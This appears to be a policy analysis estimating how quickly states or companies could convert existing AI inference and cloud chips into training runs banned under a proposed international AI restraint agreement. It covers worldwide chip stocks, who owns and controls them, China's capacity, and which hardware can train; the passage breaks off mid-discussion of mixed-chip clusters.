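# Converting civilian inference and cloud capacity into prohibited frontier AI training

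## Training, inference and what breakout means

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use the same kind of hardware for training and inference. In training, thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the model more capable. In inference, also called serving, the chips run a finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. A restraint agreement is a treaty or other binding deal that forbids or caps the training of more powerful models. If such an agreement lets existing models keep running, millions of AI chips stay in use in commercial data centers. A government or firm that wanted to break the agreement could try to switch these chips to training, which is called conversion. Faster conversion would leave others less time to notice and respond.

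*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, treats serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research as three uses of one stock of chips. In its baseline, a lab at full speed gives half its computing power to research on stronger models and 5 percent to safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Under a ban on training, the lab would still have the chips it had used for research on stronger models, but they would have to go idle or move to other work.

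No such agreement is in force, and the following steps by the United States and China do not cap training. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a regular exchange on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

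*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post from July 2026, introduces a comparison of eight proposals. The running example here is the full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

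### What the chips do

A language model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. In one training step, each group of chips runs a forward pass on its own batch of text. The chips multiply the numbers that represent the tokens by the weights, layer by layer, and then predict every next token. They compare the predictions with the real text to calculate an error. In the backward pass, the chips work through the layers in reverse and calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that error.

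The resulting set of corrections is the gradient. In a large run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different text, so each group computes a different gradient. In the standard method, the groups average their gradients over the network before changing any weights, because the copies would otherwise diverge. Every copy then applies the same correction. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and one slow link can delay all the chips.

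Answering a request takes only the forward pass. The chips process the user's text, predict one token, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Because inference doesn't compute errors or gradients, one copy of the model can serve its users without exchanging data with the other copies.

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns by predicting the next token in trillions of tokens of text and code. This stage follows the cycle above most closely and produces the model that later stages build on. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which makes training and inference harder to tell apart.

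### Counting operations and chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A forward pass costs roughly two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass about twice as much again, so training costs about six. A model with 30 billion weights that learns from 5 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. (Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

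Speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second; a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Analysts usually express the speed of a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. This unit is ambiguous because an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, with some loss of precision.

Scher and colleagues define one H100e by the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 TFLOP/s (990 in their first version). Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates of chip ownership are a standard reference, uses the 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). On Epoch AI's scale, Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 TFLOP/s in 8-bit, is about two thirds of an H100e. The difference between the definitions is easy to miss because a real H100 counts as one under both, but it matters when someone converts a count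 of chips into a training time. A million H100e perform about 10^21 operations per second on the 16-bit definition and about 2 × 10^21 on the 8-bit one. Chips that gain little from 8-bit arithmetic also score lower on Epoch AI's scale than their 16-bit speed would suggest.

Both figures are rated speeds, which no real job reaches. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a job achieves.

### What the MIRI draft bans and what it allows

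The draft sorts training runs by total FLOP.

| Training run | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A technical body under the agreement could grant exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical uses. The definition of a training run covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other process that optimises a model's weights. It excludes better prompting, which doesn't change the weights. Operations in 8-bit format count in full, so a party could not halve its total by using that format.

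Scher and colleagues set the threshold for banned training slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. They put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and count between 50 and 100 existing models above the threshold. Many of those models have published weights that cannot be recalled, so the proposal separately limits further training. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had required 9 × 10^24 FLOP. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms as well, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

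The scheme would also require any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing speed, to sit in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Chips form a set if they share a site, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) records a later amendment that also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, whatever its speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count as a covered cluster, and so would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

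The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization, and find that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At 16-bit speed, both times double. Owners of so few chips could reach the monitored band, but reaching the banned one would be impractical.

Under the proposal, large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models, provided that inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. Where they cannot, the chips must be switched off. The proposal also discusses shutting down the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A state that wanted to break the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and everyone would see it happening. The proposal forgoes that extra safety on the view that tracking and verification are feasible and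 the services are worth keeping. This tradeoff is defensible, but it depends on verification methods that are not yet mature, and it leaves the chips that serve the public available for conversion to prohibited training.

The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that merely running existing models did not obviously do enough to advance the creation of superintelligence. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that this has changed and that the newest models already speed up AI research. If that is right, a party that breaks out starts with a fleet of chips and capable AI models to help use it.

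### Breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, "likely in violation of agreements or monitoring". This definition covers several cases, including a state that must first learn to make its own AI chips and a state that has chips but must build a hidden data center. In the case of conversion, the chips and buildings already exist, and breakout time runs from the decision to break or leave the agreement until the forbidden result exists.

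A figure for breakout time is close to meaningless without a stated end point, because the choice of end point changes the figure enormously. On the draft's assumptions about speed and utilization, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. That would be a plain breach, yet the resulting model might well be weaker than some already in public service. Scher and colleagues measure breakout time to superintelligence, which nobody knows how to express in FLOP. A training run somewhat larger than the biggest ones before the agreement lies between these two end points, and the time it would take can at least be estimated.

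*AI breakout time* proposes choosing the breakout time first and deriving the limits from it. For a given breakout time, a pause that permits stronger models would have to allow fewer chips. The post recommends a target of at least two to three years, mainly so that even if the estimate is wrong, the true figure is unlikely to fall below one year. It does not calculate how many chips correspond to a given breakout time, and it describes the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. The approach is still useful because it treats breakout time as something negotiators can set.

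A party can break out openly or in secret. If it announces its withdrawal, the others can respond from the first day. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its covered clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months. Either notice period protects the others only if the departing state honours it instead of starting training immediately.

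If a secret breakout takes six months and the other parties discover it after four, they have two months left, minus the time they need to decide and act. Gan calls the usable time that remains the response window and finds that it shrinks while everyone complies. In his example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause because companies keep installing chips. A follower that starts six months behind could reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months if it cheated at the outset, but in 5.7 months if it waited two years before cheating. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for real countries, but the mechanism requires only that the stock of chips keep growing during a pause on training.

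How long a conversion would take depends on the size of the prohibited run, how many chips the party controls, what share of them it can use, how well they work together, and how long setup takes. Finding the number of chips is largely a matter of counting. Some of them may be unusable because they are poorly suited to training, their owners refuse, or they have to keep serving customers, especially if the party wants to keep the breach secret. How well the chips work together depends mainly on the network, since training requires them to exchange gradients constantly and serving does not.

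A party that converts a working data center skips most of the time it takes to build one. Finke cites four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data center so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned build for a site that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The party still has to clear the existing work off the machines, connect them in a way that suits training and get the run to work. This setup time depends heavily on what the builders designed the site for.

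## How much AI computing capacity exists and who can redirect it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips (H100e) worldwide by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on company earnings, analysts' reports and press coverage.

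Some of those chips were still in warehouses or half-built server halls. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year, which favours the higher figure. But chip makers may book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the delay between sale and use could be longer than CoreWeave's reports suggest. The difference of 4 million H100e is more than twice what OpenAI used in total.

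Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not smaller chipmakers. It does not subtract retired chips, which matters little while most of the stock is so new. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the computing power chip makers add each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A November entry in its *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e of late 2025 would have grown to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the detailed breakdowns by company and use stop at the end of 2025, so the shares below are a better guide to the present than the absolute numbers.

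### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's fleet shows how such an estimate is made. The company has never published a list of its chips, but in 2025 it disclosed that the data centers it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and that it expected 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW figure into H100e in three steps.

The first step is to decide whether the gigawatts measure the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, including its cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90 percent probability on the equipment alone, partly because the other reading would imply that OpenAI has a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. After allowing for rounding and reporting errors, Epoch AI reaches a median estimate of 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a 90 percent interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

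An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's consumption, and equipment outside the servers adds about 14 percent, for a total of 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide 1,210 H100e.

The last step is to estimate the mix of old and new chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold to all customers, shifted by the installation delay. That gives about three H100-generation chips for every two GB200-generation chips, and 945 H100e per megawatt. At 1,950 MW, the total is 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes A100s, an older chip that does less work per watt, and its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

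A second method estimates capacity from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement for the end of 2025 gives the estimates some support. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000.

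Epoch AI has weaker evidence for other developers. Its figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their computing goes to their AI laboratories, and Epoch AI describes its estimate of that share for Meta as "vibe-sy".

| Developer | Median at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval |
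|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

### What the chips are used for

The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world total if 16 million H100e were in operation, and 51 percent if only 12 million were. So at least about half of the world's working AI chips were not training or serving the models of the five best-equipped developers.

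A good part of the remaining capacity runs recommender systems, the models that rank the posts, videos and advertisements users see on social networks and video sites. These models now often have the same basic design as language models and need many of the same chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and in mid-2025 commentators guessed that 50 to 60 percent of its chips were used for recommendations. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, but Google has published no comparable figure.

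Cloud customers take another large share. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to perhaps 2 million H100e. That half includes businesses' use of Google's own Gemini models, so it overlaps with the DeepMind line in the table. Chips also go to smaller developers, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the many companies that serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI lists these uses but doesn't quantify them, and no good estimate exists for open-weight inference.

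The leading labs use at least as much computing for research as for serving customers. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. OpenAI divided its computing budget about evenly, which left around 900,000 H100e for research. These shares are close to Gan's baseline, in which 45 percent of a lab's computing serves customers. Two Chinese developers that published accounts before listing on the stock market spent a much larger share of their computing costs on research. MiniMax spent 79 percent in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 95 percent in the first half of the year. Both had little revenue at the time, so they had few paying customers to serve. In all these accounts, "training" means research in general, and final training runs are only part of it.

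Published estimates of the inference share disagree, often because they count different things. They can also be indirect. For example, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference cost at $2.7 billion by taking a reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40 percent, and treating the remaining 60 percent of revenue as the cost of inference.

How cloud partners' machines are counted can change the result by a similar amount. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI's budget excludes those machines. They may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. At that size, including them would raise the inference share for OpenAI's models from 50 to 60 percent. Anthropic pays for the machines that cloud companies use to serve its models, so its figures already include them.

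An estimate for the whole world also depends on how recommender systems are classified, since they use computing for both training and serving. Even the unit may be unclear, as Google has not explained whether its "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind used about 40 percent of Google's capacity. If half went to the cloud business, only a tenth would remain for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else, which is hard to believe. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, and its split may have changed.

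Forecasts from consultancies and market research firms deserve the same caution. IDC expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach that rate in 2026. The two forecasts almost certainly cover different kinds of spending. A forecast of inference's future share of AI computing is not useful for estimating conversion unless its author defines both inference and the total.

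### Owners, tenants and partners

Few of the developers in the table own their chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPU chips.

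OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity, usually under contracts that last several years. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the cloud company as the owner of rented chips. Several parties can have a claim on the same machine. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, outside investors own parts of some data centers, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral.

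Control of chips can also change faster than ownership, and an inspector who knows only who owns them would miss such changes. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which had until then served a competing lab. Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

The most important distinction for conversion is between chips a lab rents and chips a partner uses to serve the lab's models. A lab that rents a cluster decides what runs on it and can move it from serving to research. When Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model from its own servers, OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines, in which case it could not reassign them. Partner-run serving made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic paid for that computing, but Epoch AI's caution that a lab may not control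 partner-run machines applies there too.

### What a lab or a cloud company could command

In late 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e and used about half of them for research. If a ban on training had ended that research, the company could have broken the ban with those 900,000 H100e while keeping every customer's service running. Converting the serving half as well would have roughly doubled its training capacity, but millions of users would have noticed the outage. The serving chips are therefore a reserve for a leading lab, and an agreement more urgently needs to address the research chips. Inspectors can at least check that idle chips are switched off, but research chips that the lab has moved to serving look like the rest of the fleet.

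A lab that rents its buildings from a cloud company depends on that company for power and network access. The company can cut off both, so the lab could secretly convert the computing capacity to prohibited training only if the company cooperated or didn't notice.

A cloud company that wanted to train a banned model itself would have more chips, but it would have to break more contracts to use them all. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 2.6 to 4.6 million. Roughly half, about 1.7 million H100e, served its own laboratory and products. Google could redirect that half on its own authority, though taking all of it would harm search and advertising. The other half is rented to cloud customers, including competing AI labs, for the length of their contracts.

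The United States has little spare AI computing capacity to make these choices easier. By May 2026, AI chip production had become "a binding constraint" on the growth of computing capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Rental prices per chip had risen about 30 percent that year. When a provider withdraws a chip in such a market, its user almost always wants it back. A ban on training would ease the shortage immediately, because so much of the labs' own demand comes from research.

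### What a government could command

A government can in principle take control of every chip on its territory, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites an estimate, based on customs records, that about 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At those shares, about 14 million of the 20 million H100e of late 2025 would be in the United States and about 2 million in China.

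These figures are upper limits on what a government could redirect. National law and the companies' willingness to help would determine whether it could lawfully take over private data centers and how soon their staff would be running its training job. It is easier to imagine a government working with one or two cooperative cloud companies than seizing the whole national stock, and in the United States one or two companies would still provide millions of H100e. American companies also own data centers abroad, where the host government controls the site and the US government can pressure only the owner.

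The national total does not show where the chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to map 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (*AI data centers*). Its researchers had not yet mapped the rest. A government has better information about its own territory, but a foreign inspector might start with little more than this map.

### China's capacity

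Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing capacity run from 5 to 15 percent. *Weekly* relays figures showing that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or about 1.16 million H100e. That count includes legally bought chips and chips made by Huawei, but excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. An older dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put China's share at 15 percent, but it covered only the large clusters that its compilers could identify.

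ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can access a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Origin of the chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
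| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The rented chips account for much of the disagreement. Without them, about 1.8 million H100e remain, or 9 percent of the world stock, which is close to Epoch AI's 10 percent for chips that ended up in China. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. In a separate estimate, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese models would need for training and serving, and also got about 2.8 million.

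Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock inside China. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are a problem for a restraint agreement because a declaration based on sales records would miss them.

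A Chinese government that broke an agreement might not get much use from the million H100e abroad, mainly because another government could order the data centers to shut down. Many of them are in Southeast Asia, where both the host country and the American suppliers would have some influence over their use. ChinaTalk argues that latency, the delay over long distances, makes the chips unsuitable for large training runs. This is a weaker obstacle, because the chips in one foreign data center could train a model together and send only the result to China.

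Converting other chips to H100e also understates how many users China's fleet could serve. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Together they count as only 224,000 H100e, but the H20 combines slow arithmetic with fast memory, which suits it to inference.

### Horinger and the question of idle chips

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. To decide when a building had started operating, Epoch AI's analysts looked for spinning fans on the cooling towers, water vapour above them and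 cars parked outside.

By August 2026 the Horinger campus had about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, up from 19,000 H100e in June 2025. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, half as much as the Nvidia chips in the OpenAI estimate. If one of China's largest sites holds about 80,000 H100e out of a national stock near 2 million, the rest must be spread over many sites. A Chinese conversion would have to connect dozens of sites to match the scale of a leading American lab, or else use far fewer chips.

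The gap is unlikely to close soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to about 2 million H100e, nearly twice what Chinese companies owned on paper at the end of 2025.

Idle chips could in theory make China's position stronger than its total computing capacity suggests, because a government could use them without disrupting any service. There is little solid evidence on how many there are. The most concrete figure is that about 76 percent of racks in the Horinger development zone are reportedly occupied, and Epoch AI scales down its estimates for Huawei's buildings accordingly. This suggests that Horinger has room for new hardware, but it doesn't show how many chips in China are idle, since empty racks contain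 no chips and occupied racks may hold unused ones.

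## Whether chips that serve users can also train

An estimate in H100e measures how fast chips do arithmetic. To train a model, a chip also needs memory for gradients and related data, precise enough number formats, software for the backward pass, and fast links to other chips. Almost all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 met these requirements, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon sell largely the same chips for training and serving. Specialised inference chips are becoming more common, though some could probably train too, but more slowly.

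### What training requires

The largest difference between serving and training is in memory. To serve a model, chips store its weights and a cache of each user's conversation. To train it, they also store the gradient and the records of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Developers usually do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, because 16-bit rounding would erase many of the small changes.

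| Stored for each weight during training | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Second copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Average of recent gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

Keeping both averages in 16 bits would cut the total to 12 bytes. Serving a model takes far less memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. Training a model of that size at 16 bytes per weight would take 16,000 gigabytes, or 32 times as much. Seven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the weights for serving, while training would need 200.

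Even so, memory seldom prevents a large fleet from training. A developer can split the 16,000 gigabytes across many chips, and 100,000 H100s have 500 times that much memory. The backward pass also uses activations, which are intermediate results from the forward pass. Chips without enough space to store them can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

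Numerical precision rules out more hardware for training than memory does. Gradients contain many very small numbers, which a coarse format rounds to zero. Most developers have trained in 16-bit formats. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits and kept higher precision for the sensitive steps. Serving often works well at 4 bits, so a chip advertised by its 4-bit speed may be much slower in training.

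The backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of matrix multiplications as the forward pass, and any chip with programmable matrix units can do them. The obstacle is usually software. Engineers need efficient code for the backward version of each operation and for the optimizer, and that code has to run reliably on thousands of chips. Such code exists for Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. For a chip that has only ever served models, a party might have to write much of it. Training also needs fast links between the chips.

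Companies build separate inference chips because inference and training strain different parts of the hardware. To produce one token for each user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, however few users it is serving. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic speed, rather than memory speed, becomes the limit. A training step processes many tokens together, so the chips do much more arithmetic for each read. An inference chip's faster memory therefore does little to speed up training, but it doesn't hinder it.

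### How much of the installed base can train

Epoch AI judges that the five chip makers in its ownership data supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Their AI chips are mostly general-purpose, except for Inferentia, which Amazon designed for inference. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 provided about 40 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind uses TPUs for both training and inference, according to Epoch AI. An Amazon campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's computing, had Trainium2 chips with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s.

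The H20, Nvidia's export-compliant chip for China, is the largest clear exception. It can run the same training software as an H100, but it takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore only about 1 percent of the world's H100 equivalents (H100e). This measure already accounts for the H20's slower speed, so discounting the chips again would count that limitation twice.

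Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-center GPU, is a smaller exception. Epoch AI rounds its sales down to zero because it lacks information on them. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, while Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 had brought in about $126 billion by October 2025. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips, but produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

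| Group | Examples | Rough share of H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training and serving | Nvidia H100 and GB200, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | 95% or more |
| Chips mainly for inference that train slowly or with difficulty | Nvidia H20 and L40, Microsoft Maia 200 | 2–5% |
| Chips that cannot practically train | Groq's chip, chips with fixed weights | Under 1% |

The percentages are rough. Only the H20 figure comes from an estimate of chip numbers, and the rest is an allowance of a few percent for everything Epoch AI leaves out or cannot separate. An error of several percentage points would hardly change the amount of capacity available for conversion.

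### Chips built for inference

Microsoft's Maia chips show how a product line can move away from training. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* notes that the first generation, Maia 100, was aimed at both training and inference. Microsoft describes the next chip, Maia 200, as purpose-built for efficient inference and advertises its 4-bit speed. According to *Maia 200*, an entry on Glenn Lockwood's website, the chip's matrix engine handles only 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. Calculations in 16 or 32 bits go to a separate vector engine, which is normally much slower.

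That rules out fast training by the usual 16-bit method, but DeepSeek's example suggests that an 8-bit run might work. Maia 200 is otherwise well equipped, with 216 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as H100. Microsoft's *Maia 200* promises fast "collective operations" across as many as 6,144 chips. In these operations, chips combine their numbers, for example to average gradients. A party with many Maia 200s would probably find the missing training software a bigger problem than the hardware.

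The next generation, Maia 300, will matter more because Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of it from 2027. The company announced the chip in October 2026, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that it will become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products. A rack holds 96 chips and draws 167 kilowatts, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Microsoft Maia 300 Accelerator Chip*. At that rate, one gigawatt could power about 570,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

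One such rack of Maia 300 chips has 27.6 terabytes of memory, enough for the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model. Each chip reads memory at 18 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a GB200. Microsoft promotes the chip's low-precision formats and its token output per megawatt, and IEEE ComSoc gives no figure for its training speed. Maia 300 provisionally belongs with the chips that train slowly or with difficulty, but figures for its speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would settle the question.

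Some designs rule out training much more firmly. Groq's chip has no external high-speed memory and keeps everything in about 230 megabytes on the chip, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an anonymous benchmark site. Serving a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits per weight would take about 300 of these chips. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take nearly 4,900, not counting memory for activations, and training a trillion-weight model would take about 70,000. But relying on on-chip memory doesn't always rule out training. Cerebras's chip, which is the size of a dinner plate, also relies on it, but the company has trained models by feeding in the weights from outside the chip.

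Chips with fixed weights are the most specialized for inference. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, which saves the time and energy of reading them from memory. Such a chip cannot train that model or any other.

Even these chips could help with one part of a training program, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data both depend on inference. Microsoft already uses Maia 200 to generate synthetic data, according to NAND Research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems when training its R1 model to reason. A party could generate such data on inference chips and keep its general chips for adjusting the weights. A chip with fixed weights would be less useful because it could only produce text from one unchanging model.

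### Colossus 1 and mixed chips

A fleet of general chips may still train poorly if it combines several generations. The best-known example is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* says in its headline that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok", xAI's family of models. The article relies on an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. It reported that xAI's utilization was only 11 percent, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

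The headline is wrong if taken literally. xAI said in its 2025 announcements that it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus. The article itself calls the site Grok's original cluster and reports that xAI has since moved its core training to Colossus 2, which has only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The narrower claim, that mixed chips made Colossus 1 inefficient, rests on a sound mechanism, but judging by the numbers, the effect appears much smaller than claimed.

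The chips average their gradients after every step, so if each chip gets an equal share of the work, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest, which engineers call the straggler effect. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if an H100 takes one second to finish its share, a GB200 takes 0.4 seconds and is idle for the other 0.6.

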